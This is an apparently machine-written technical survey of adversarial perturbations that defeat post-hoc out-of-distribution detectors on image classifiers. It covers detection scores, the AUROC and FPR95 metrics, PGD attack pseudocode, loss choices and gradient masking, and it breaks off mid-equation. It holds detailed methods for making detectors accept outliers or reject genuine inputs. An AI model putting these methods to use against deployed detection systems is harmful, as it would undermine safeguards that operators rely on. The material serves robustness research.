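# Small Perturbations That Defeat Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Scores

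## Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because an image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. A network with ten classes of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a mountain as an animal or a vehicle, often with high confidence. An OOD detector flags such images so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. Images from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID).

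Many of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a trained classifier. They compute a single number, the detection score, from values inside the frozen network. The score works reasonably well on ordinary photographs but is far less reliable when someone deliberately alters an image. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) shifted each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, a change that is hard to see. The oldest baseline detector, which is still widely used, then missed practically every outlier.

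### From pixels to a decision

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Successive layers transform these numbers, and the second-to-last layer outputs the feature vector, a list of a few hundred activations that summarises the image. The last layer combines these activations into ten logits, one raw number per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

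Because the softmax probabilities must add up to one, the output cannot represent "none of these". The exponential makes this worse by turning modest gaps between logits into large gaps in probability. With three classes and logits of 3, 2 and 1, the top probability is 67%, and raising the first logit to 5 increases it to 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They also found that noise and other out-of-distribution images tend to receive lower top probabilities than genuine test images do. The top probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence by itself but a useful way to rank images, so they proposed it as a detection score, known as the softmax baseline.

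Later detectors tap the same chain at other points. Of the 21 that Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared, seven read the logits or probabilities, four read the feature vector and seven combine the two. Two more use earlier layers and one uses gradients. Whatever a detector reads, it ends with one number S(x) for the image x, and a threshold λ turns that number into a decision:

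$$
G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}
$$

A high score therefore means that the input is familiar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) use the opposite convention, in which a high score means OOD. Negating the score converts between the two.

Choosing λ means trading off false alarms on ID images against missed outliers. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) follows the usual convention of setting λ so that 95% of ID images pass. An operator can find this value using only held-out ID images, but the detector will then wrongly flag one ID image in twenty. If a camera delivers 9,900 ID images and 100 outliers, the operator gets about 495 false alarms, even if the detector catches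 every outlier.

### Why practitioners add detectors after training

Retraining a large classifier takes a lot of computation and may change its accuracy on the images it is meant for. Krumpl and colleagues say the main attractions of post-hoc methods are that they avoid retraining and require no prior exposure to OOD data, which nobody has before deployment. Many also need little computation. When Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 images, the softmax baseline added almost nothing to the network's normal running time. Others were slower by orders of magnitude, and detectors that compare an image with stored feature vectors from the training set also use a lot of memory.

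Post-hoc detectors are convenient, and they sacrifice little detection quality, at least on large datasets. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from post-hoc detectors applied to normally trained networks. On the small CIFAR datasets, methods that change the training did better.

A post-hoc detector depends entirely on its backbone, the trained network whose values it reads. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that shared an architecture and training set and differed only in training recipe. Detection quality varied strongly with the recipe, the effect differed between detectors, and no detector was best in every case.

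### OpenOOD and its dataset pairs

Researchers test a detector by taking one dataset as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD. For years every group picked its own pairs, which made results hard to compare. OpenOOD, an open-source benchmark that first appeared in 2022, fixed the pairs, the splits and the code, and version 1.5 covers about 40 methods. Its main pairings are these:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
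|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures surface patterns, Places365 scenes, and iNaturalist plants and animals. NINCO has 5,879 images hand-picked to contain no ImageNet class.

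The original *OpenOOD* paper (2022) separates near-OOD from far-OOD images by the kind of shift. Near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also have an obviously different style or domain. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a clean near-OOD pair because both come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, so they share a style and differ only in their classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR classes.

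The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear on ImageNet, because with 1,000 varied classes it is hard to say which outliers are semantically close. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so near-OOD is harder than far-OOD partly by construction.

The standard sets contain no deliberately altered images. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) objected to this gap in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* and extended the benchmark with attacked datasets. Gursoy and Mansard, whose October 2026 detector combines three signals from a frozen network, generated their attacked images with OpenOOD's attack interface.

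### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Suppose a detector gives three ID images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD images the scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in eight of the nine ID–OOD pairs, all except the pair with scores 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

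A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a rough scale, which they call debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80 to 90% good, 70 to 80% fair, and below 60% a fail. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the softmax baseline scored 88% on near-OOD and 91% on far-OOD images with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, and 76% and 85% with ImageNet. With CIFAR-100, it scored higher on near-OOD images (80%) than on far-OOD images (78%), so far-OOD images are not always easier to detect.

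Unlike AUROC, FPR95 measures performance at a particular threshold. It is the share of OOD images that pass when λ is set to let through 95% of the ID images. The example has only three ID images, so all three must pass, which puts λ at 0.6. One of the three OOD images, the one that scores 0.7, also passes, so FPR95 is 33%.

Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

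### Perturbations, budgets and access

Detection scores depend on more than what an image shows. Under OpenOOD's definition, a blurred image of an ID class is still ID. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected ID images to the ImageNet test, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, although nobody had chosen those changes to mislead a detector.

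An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. An attacker who targets an OOD detector tries to change its verdict of "ID" or "OOD".

The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can change at once. The cap approximates the requirement that the image look the same to a person. Stoica and colleagues test budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, while Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, use 16/255 by default. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise at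 16/255 barely affected the systems that Inkawhich and colleagues tested, whereas an optimized perturbation at half that budget had an effect they call devastating.

How well an attacker can optimize a perturbation depends on their access to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel influences the score. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. They can still optimize the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and may for example know the architecture but not the weights.

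The white-box case is more realistic for post-hoc detectors than it sounds, because an attacker can guess which backbone a detector uses. These detectors are appealing because they work with an off-the-shelf backbone, and Inkawhich and colleagues note that a few publicly downloadable models account for much of the use.

### Attacks in two directions

A score-raising attack perturbs an OOD image until the detector accepts it. The classifier then assigns one of its labels to an input that belongs to none of its classes, without any warning. A score-lowering attack perturbs an ID image until the detector rejects it, so the system discards good input or overloads a human reviewer with it.

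Return to the three ID images at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with λ fixed at 0.6, and let an attacker raise the scores of the outliers:

| | OOD scores | Pairs in order | AUROC | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 8 of 9 | 89% | 1 of 3 |
| Attack to the limit | 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 3 of 3 |
| Attack that stops past λ | 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 3 of 3 |

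A score that carries no information gives an AUROC of 50%. An attack can push the AUROC lower by raising the outliers' scores above the ID scores, so that the ranking starts to reverse. Values below 50% occasionally occur without an attack. In one of the benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues, a detector called RankFeat had an AUROC of 38% on far-OOD images.

Reversing the rule to treat high scores as suspicious does not solve the problem, because the operator does not know which images someone has altered. In the example, the reversed rule would put 6 of 9 pairs in the correct order under the full attack, but only 1 of 9 when there is no attack.

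The last row matters most for a deployed system. The operator fixed λ in advance on clean ID images, so an attacker's image only has to score above λ, not above genuine images. All three outliers pass, even though the AUROC of 67% still looks passable. The same thing happens in practice. Inkawhich and colleagues optimized noise images on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then tested them on a third version. With pet breeds as the ID classes, the AUROC was 80%, "good" on the scale above, yet 69% of the noise images passed the 95% threshold.

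AUROC remains useful when FPR95 is close to 100%, because it can still show how much more damage a stronger attack does. Stoica and colleagues ran white-box score-raising attacks on the softmax baseline with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and averaged the results over OpenOOD's outlier sets. At a budget of 2/255, AUROC was 58% and FPR95 was already 93%. At 4/255, FPR95 had risen only to 99%, while AUROC had dropped to 25%. At 8/255, AUROC was 4%, meaning that outliers almost always scored higher than ID inputs.

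Score-lowering attacks reduce the same baseline's AUROC somewhat less, to 28% at 8/255. FPR95 is an awkward measure of these attacks because recomputing the threshold on attacked ID images lowers it along with the scores, whereas a deployed detector's threshold stays fixed. The share of attacked ID images that fall below that fixed threshold is more informative. For pet photographs attacked at 16/255, Inkawhich and colleagues report a share of 99% on the CLIP model they optimized against and an average of 90% on models they did not.

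## How an attack on a detection score is computed

To make a detector accept an outlier, an attacker solves an optimization problem. Let x be the image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, δ the perturbation, and S the detection score. The attacker looks for

$$
\max_{\delta}\; S(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1 \;\text{ for every pixel value } i
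$$

The second constraint keeps the result a valid image. A score-lowering attack minimizes S under the same constraints.

For a large network, finding the true maximum is impractical. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that their attacks therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case error. A perturbation that fools the detector proves it is vulnerable, but an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

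### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, using the same procedure that computes gradients during training. The gradient has one entry g_i for each pixel value, which says how fast the score rises as that value increases. For a small perturbation,

$$
S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i
$$

Every δ_i has the same cap, so the best choice under this approximation is to move each pixel value by the full ε in the direction of the sign of g_i. The score then rises by ε times the sum of all |g_i|. Each pixel value contributes very little, but every contribution raises the score, whereas in a random perturbation most of them cancel. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image had the same size, the optimized perturbation would move the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as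 a typical random one. This is why random noise barely affected the systems that Inkawhich and colleagues tested.

The approximation holds only close to x, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

```
x' ← clip(x + random values in [−ε, ε], 0, 1)
best ← x'
repeat N times:
    g  ← gradient of S with respect to the pixels, at x'
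    x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
    x' ← clip(x', x − ε, x + ε)
    x' ← clip(x', 0, 1)
    if S(x') > S(best): best ← x'
return best
```

The random start helps when the gradient at the original image is flat or misleading, and it lets the attacker repeat the search from different points. The first clipping inside the loop, called the "projection", keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. For example, on the 0-to-255 scale with ε = 8, a pixel that was originally 120 can rise to at most 128. If it has reached 127.8 and the next step adds 0.5, the clipping lowers the result from 128.3 to 128.

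An attacker facing a deployed detector can stop as soon as the score passes the threshold λ, but researchers who want to find the lowest possible AUROC run all N steps. In *HALO*, a paper about training detectors to resist attacks, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) use ε = 8/255 and 40 steps of 0.5/255. Together, these steps can move a pixel value by 20/255, enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. They run the attack on pixel values between 0 and 1, before the rescaling that the network expects, so ε measures the change to the picture itself.

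Forty steps were enough for their network, whose average AUROC under score-raising attacks was 80.2% after 5 steps and 79.6% after both 40 and 120. Forty steps are not enough for every network, however. *ATOM* (2020) is another paper on robust training by the team behind *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. In it, Chen, Li and colleagues attacked first with 40 steps, then with 100 steps and five random starts. For one detector with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the stronger attack lowered AUROC from 59% to 49%.

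### Choosing what to maximize

The obvious objective for an attack is the detection score itself. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) follows the gradient of each detector's score for 30 steps on 128 outliers. Fort sets no perturbation limit in advance, but records the score and the largest pixel change along the way and uses these to compute the AUROC at any chosen perturbation size. For the softmax baseline on a large network, a maximum pixel change of 1/255 lowers AUROC from 94% to 27%. An attack that kept all 30 steps within that limit would probably lower it at least as much.

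Many papers replace the score with a loss that works for several detectors at once. For detectors that read the softmax probabilities, a common choice is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output. With K classes, logits z_k and probabilities F_k, it is

$$
L(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F_k(x) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k
$$

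L takes its smallest value, log K, when all classes are equally probable. Raising L on an outlier moves the output away from uniform, so the network looks confident, while lowering it on an ID image makes the network look undecided. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do both, and the *ATOM* experiments use L to raise the scores of outliers. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen and colleagues lower L on ID images, but on outliers they minimize the entropy of the output, −Σ F_k log F_k, which is lowest when one class has all the probability.

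Other detectors require different losses. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the features' normal spread. Its original version does this at several layers and feeds the results into a logistic regression, which outputs the probability p that the image is ID. Chen and colleagues attack this final model by maximizing −log(1 − p) for an outlier, which is the logistic regression's loss when the correct label is OOD. The gradient flows back through all the layers at once, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which layer to target.

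A fourth option is to ignore the detector. The attacker picks an ID image t and minimizes the distance between the feature vector of x + δ and that of t. If the two vectors match exactly, every score computed from the feature vector, or from the logits that depend on it, is the same for both images. The attacker need not know which of these scores the operator uses. Inkawhich and colleagues attack CLIP's image encoder this way. But matching several hundred feature values is harder than raising one score, so a failed match is weak evidence that the detector would withstand a direct attack.

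### When the objective does not match the score

A substitute loss is only as good as its agreement with the score. Consider a classifier with three classes and two possible outputs:

| Probabilities | Top probability | Cross-entropy to uniform, L | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.03 | 0.39 |
| 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.77 | 0.70 |

An attacker who maximizes L prefers the second output, because L grows without limit as the probability of any one class approaches zero. The softmax baseline gives that output a much lower score than the first, and entropy ranks the two in the right order. In practice, L still works well against softmax scores, since moving away from uniform usually also raises the top probability, but the example shows that the search can use its perturbation budget to raise L without raising the detection score.

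A single small step that follows the signs of the loss gradient raises the detection score only at pixels where the score gradient has the same sign, and lowers it at the others. Suppose all entries of the score gradient have equal magnitude and the signs agree at 60% of the pixels. The gains at 60% of the pixels minus the losses at 40% leave 20% of the increase that a step following the score gradient's signs would produce. At 50% agreement, the step does no better than random noise.

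Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix. They use L against a detector based on the Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. This score does not depend on how uniform the softmax output is, so they warn that their attack may overestimate the detector's robustness. They do not build an attack tailored to this score because the existing one already lowers the AUROC considerably.

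That reasoning is sound for showing that the detector is vulnerable, but not for comparing detectors. On their network, score-raising attacks lowered AUROC by 9 points for the Relative Mahalanobis detector and by 11 points for the softmax baseline. The smaller drop could mean that the Relative Mahalanobis detector is more robust or that the attacks were less suited to it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an attack on the Relative Mahalanobis score itself, such as Fort's.

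### What blocks the gradient

Even a matched objective fails if its gradient is uninformative. A saturated softmax can cause this. When the top probability is p, its gradient with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 but only 0.000001 at p = 0.999999. A PGD step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient is harmless unless it is so small that rounding errors can determine its sign. The problem is worst for score-lowering attacks, which start from images that the classifier already recognises with near certainty.

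Attacks usually avoid vanishing gradients by working with logits instead of probabilities. The gradient of L with respect to a logit is F_k − 1/K, which stays well away from zero when one class dominates. The logistic regression in the Mahalanobis detector also flattens out. The gradient of −log(1 − p) with respect to the weighted sum inside the model is p, which is close to zero for an outlier that the detector confidently rejects. Maximizing the weighted sum itself avoids this and leaves the ranking of images unchanged.

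Saturation can also distort the AUROC after a successful attack. In the *ATOM* experiments of Chen and colleagues, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 14% under attack at 8/255. On the same network, ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, which divides the logits by 1,000 before applying the softmax, has an AUROC of 0.2%. The baseline is probably no more robust than ODIN. Its AUROC is between 13.6% and 14.2% on all six outlier datasets, which is suspiciously uniform for images as different as house numbers and textures. Nearly all attacked outliers probably reach a top probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, as do about 27% of the clean ID images. A tie counts as half in the AUROC, so ties with 27% of the ID images would give an AUROC of just under 14%.

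A detector that outputs only "yes" or "no" has no useful gradient, because its output is constant except where it jumps. ROWL, a classifier retrained with an extra class for outliers, is such a detector. Chen and colleagues instead attack the probability of the extra class, which varies smoothly. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, ROWL accepts 99.98% of the attacked outliers, although the AUROC is 49%. The AUROC can hardly fall further, because an accepted outlier can only tie with an accepted ID image.

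Nearest-neighbour selection is a milder obstacle. Some detectors score an image by its distance to, for example, the tenth-closest feature vector in a stored training set. This distance has an ordinary gradient as long as the same training image remains the tenth-closest. When another image takes its place, the gradient changes direction abruptly, and the search may zigzag. The attacker can look up the neighbours again at each step, average the distance over several of them, or match the features of an ID image as described above.

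ODIN poses a different difficulty because it takes its own gradient step before scoring an image. It shifts each pixel value by a small amount η in the direction that increases the top probability, which tends to increase more for ID images than for outliers. Differentiating through this step exactly requires the derivative of a sign function, which is zero almost everywhere. A common workaround is to treat the shift as a constant, take the gradient at the shifted image and recompute the shift at every attack step.

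Chen and colleagues leave the shift out of their attack. Their loss for ODIN uses the network's ordinary softmax output, and they also skip the similar preprocessing step in the Mahalanobis detector. For CIFAR-10 they set η to 0.0014, about a third of their smallest attack budget of 1/255. ODIN's step also moves every image towards higher confidence, so it does not undo an attack that raises the score. Still, the mismatch may make both detectors look more robust than they are at small budgets.

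Scores that involve randomness need one more adjustment, which is to average the gradient over several random draws.

To check whether blocked gradients make a detector look robust, researchers compare PGD with attacks that do not use the detector's gradient. These attacks have less information and should do less damage, so if they do more, something is wrong with the gradient. Lyons Keenan and colleagues made this comparison on their own network, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. AUROC was 86% without an attack and 68% under PGD. It was 78% both with perturbations optimized on a different detector and under Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. PGD lowered AUROC the most, so there was no sign of blocked gradients.

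### An attack that needs no gradient

The *ATOM* paper also contains a much simpler black-box attack. Chen and colleagues take each outlier and apply 15 common types of image corruption, such as noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity. They run the detector on all 75 versions and keep the one it scores as most ID.

The table gives AUROC/FPR95, averaged over six outlier datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID. All ID images are clean. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give nearly uniform probabilities on a large collection of sample outliers, so it is not post-hoc.

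| Detector | Clean outliers | Best of 75 corruptions | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 92% / 51% | 58% / 100% | 14% / 100% |
| ODIN | 95% / 22% | 51% / 99% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 90% / 27% | 44% / 92% | 12% / 95% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99% / 4% | 91% / 56% | 0.3% / 100% |

Corruptions do much of their damage because the attacker can choose among many corrupted versions of an image. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of the 75 would pass 98% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because versions of the same picture are not independent, but it helps explain why ordinary blur and noise look so harmful here. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) tested detectors on images with 22 types of corruption and found that corruption could make detection either significantly better or significantly worse, and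 an attacker keeps only the cases where it gets worse.

The corruptions also have no pixel budget, and severe ones are plainly visible, so they are not evidence that the detector is sensitive to invisible changes. Still, someone with no knowledge of the network and 75 attempts per image can use them to get most outliers past any one of these four detectors, although Outlier Exposure stops 44% of them.

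### From noise to natural outliers

The first demonstrations started from noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so the three researchers searched for high-confidence inputs within that limit.

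Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had every pixel value drawn at random. The images were then blurred, because unblurred noise lacks the smooth variation of photographs, and their contrast was stretched back to the full range. Starting from each image, PGD took 200 steps of size 0.0075, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, to maximize the logarithm of the top softmax probability. The networks were classifiers for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

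A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, and the change would be obvious on a photograph. The size matters less here because the starting image is noise with no content to preserve, so the result only has to keep looking like noise. Hein and colleagues report that the optimized images have no structure resembling the ID data.

They also tried training a classifier to give uniform probabilities on noise images, but it still produced high confidence on images close to them. Hein told RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* that when they search for such an image, "we are always successful". Low confidence on a set of outliers is therefore not evidence of low confidence on nearby images.

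Noise makes a clean test, but it is a limited threat because few attackers have a reason to submit it. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) starts from natural outliers instead. It uses 11 networks trained on three image datasets, with outliers for each dataset taken from five others. In its targeted attack, the attacker picks a class in advance and perturbs the outlier until the classifier assigns it to that class with high confidence. If the detector relies on the softmax output, the same perturbation also defeats the detector.

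In a CIFAR-10 example from Sehwag and colleagues, the classifier has a mean confidence of 0.99 on in-distribution images and 0.53 on clean outliers, which it labels as trucks, ships, horses and other classes. After the attack, it labels all the outliers as cats, with a mean confidence of 1.00. Sehwag and colleagues also tested two detectors, ODIN and a classifier trained to be unsure about outliers. The detectors caught close to 85% of clean outliers but missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones.

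A targeted attack lets the attacker choose the label under which an image is accepted, whereas an attack that only raises the score leaves that choice to the classifier. Sehwag and colleagues applied the idea to a commercial content-moderation service and also used physical objects to fool traffic-sign classifiers. In follow-up work, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* reports a success rate close to 100% for an attack on complete systems of detector and classifier.

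Both groups only altered outliers. Chen and colleagues say they were the first to attack ID images as well. They argue that false rejections can be just as dangerous, for example when a car discards the image of a stop sign. In their main experiment they attack both kinds of image at once, with ten steps of 1/255. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier datasets:

| Detector | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
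|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 92% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| ODIN | 94% | 28% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 89% | 33% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99% | 25% | 6.0% | 1.5% |

A change of 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, can reverse the ranking for all four detectors, but the effect depends on the ID dataset. For CIFAR-100, this change lowers the softmax baseline's AUROC from 72% to 2%. For German traffic signs, it lowers the AUROC from 98% to 73%, and a change of 4/255 lowers it to 6%.

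These figures are not directly comparable with results for attacks in one direction. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that raising the outliers' scores while lowering the ID scores effectively doubles the budget, because the gap closes from both sides. In their test with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacking only the ID images lowers AUROC from 86% to 66%, attacking only the outliers lowers it to 68%, and attacking both lowers it to 45%.

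## Softmax, temperature-scaled and energy scores under attack

Many post-hoc detectors compute their scores from the logits alone and differ only in the formula they use. On ordinary images, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, cut the share of missed outliers from 51% to 33% by replacing the softmax baseline's score with an energy score computed from the same logits. The choice of formula matters much less under attack, because a perturbation that raises one logit far enough above the others raises all of these scores.

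### Five ways to combine the logits

As before, z_k is the logit of class k, F_k is its softmax probability, and K is the number of classes. The predicted class m is the one with the largest logit.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $F_m = \max_k F_k$ |
| Maximum logit | $z_m = \max_k z_k$ |
| Energy score | $E = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ |
| Generalized entropy (GEN) | $-\sum_k F_k^{\gamma}(1-F_k)^{\gamma}$, with γ between 0 and 1 |
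| ODIN | the MSP of a slightly shifted image, after dividing the logits by a temperature T |

MSP, the softmax baseline's score, drops whenever several classes fit an image equally well. If two dog breeds have logits of 10 and eight other classes have logits of 0, MSP is only 0.50, even though the network responds strongly to the image. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out that this happens often when a network has hundreds of classes and many look alike. They proposed using the maximum logit instead, which stays at 10 in the example however many breeds tie for the highest logit. Compared with MSP, it raised mean AUROC from 76% to 86% on a network with 365 scene classes and from 85% to 87% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the gain was 0.14 points.

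The energy score, also known as log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the maximum logit. In the example it is 10.7. (Liu, Owens and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so their detector uses the negative energy.) It is related to MSP by

$$
\log F_m = z_m - E
$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other loses part of the signal. Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and a house number that have almost the same MSP (1.00 and 0.99) but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six outlier datasets, average AUROC was 91.9% with the energy score and 90.9% with MSP, although MSP did better on house numbers and textures. The best treatment of the smaller logits also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) reports tests on ImageNet-style architectures in which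 subtracting the smaller logits' contribution, as MSP does, worked better on one network, and adding it, as the energy score does, worked better on another.

Liu, Owens and colleagues also argue that the energy score follows the probability density of the training data, but the usual training loss does not guarantee this. The loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy score but not the loss. Training tends to raise the correct logit on training images, but it does not force the energy score to be low on other images.

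*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) proposes a score for classifiers that reveal only their softmax probabilities, as many commercial ones do. The score is a generalized entropy that magnifies small departures from complete certainty. With two classes at 99% and 1%, ordinary entropy is 8% of its maximum, while generalized entropy with γ = 0.1 is 72%. For networks with many classes, the score sums over only the most probable ones, because random variation among hundreds of tiny probabilities would otherwise dominate it. Across six ImageNet classifiers, GEN's average AUROC was at least 3.5% higher than that of the other detectors compared.

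ODIN changes both the softmax and the image:

$$
S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\tilde{x})/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log F_m^{(T)}(x)\big)
$$

where F^(T) is the softmax after division by T. With T = 1,000 and η = 0.0012, Liang and colleagues reduced the share of Tiny ImageNet crops that a CIFAR-10 network accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was much smaller for similar images. When they trained the same type of network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, the share fell only from 84% to 81%.

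### What each gradient does

Write ∇z_k for the gradient of logit k with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the maximum logit is ∇z_m. For the energy score, the chain rule gives

$$
\nabla E = \sum_k F_k\,\nabla z_k
$$

The gradient of the energy score with respect to the input is an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. All the weights are positive, so raising any logit while holding the others fixed raises the score. An attack can therefore raise the score without favoring any class. In practice it soon concentrates on one class, because a logit that exceeds the others gets a larger weight at the next step.

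For MSP it is easier to differentiate the logarithm, which has the same maximum:

$$
\nabla \log F_m = \nabla z_m - \sum_k F_k\,\nabla z_k = \sum_{k \ne m} F_k\,(\nabla z_m - \nabla z_k)
$$

The attack has to widen the gap between the top logit and the other logits by raising the top logit, lowering the others, or both. The gradient of MSP itself is F_m times this expression.

Raising MSP is the same problem as a targeted adversarial attack on the classifier, except that the attacker may choose any class as the target. For a fixed class k, maximizing log F_k means minimizing the ordinary classification loss for the label k. The largest MSP within the budget is the best result over all K such attacks:

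$$
\max_{\delta}\,\max_k F_k(x+\delta) = \max_k\,\max_{\delta} F_k(x+\delta)
$$

An attacker defeats MSP on an outlier if any of these K attacks (one per class) succeeds. PGD normally targets whichever class currently has the highest probability, but a more thorough attacker can target each class in turn and keep the image with the highest MSP.

The gradient of GEN, when the sum covers all classes, is

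$$
\nabla S_{\text{GEN}} = \gamma \sum_k F_k^{\gamma}(1-F_k)^{\gamma-1}(2F_k-1)\Big(\nabla z_k - \sum_j F_j\,\nabla z_j\Big)
$$

The factor 2F_k − 1 is positive only for a class with more than half of the probability. Once such a class exists, an attack that raises GEN increases that class's probability relative to the others, as an attack on MSP does.

For ODIN, treat the detector's own shift as a constant. The gradient of the log score at the shifted image is then the MSP gradient with the tempered probabilities, divided by T. At T = 1,000 those probabilities are all close to 1/K, so

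$$
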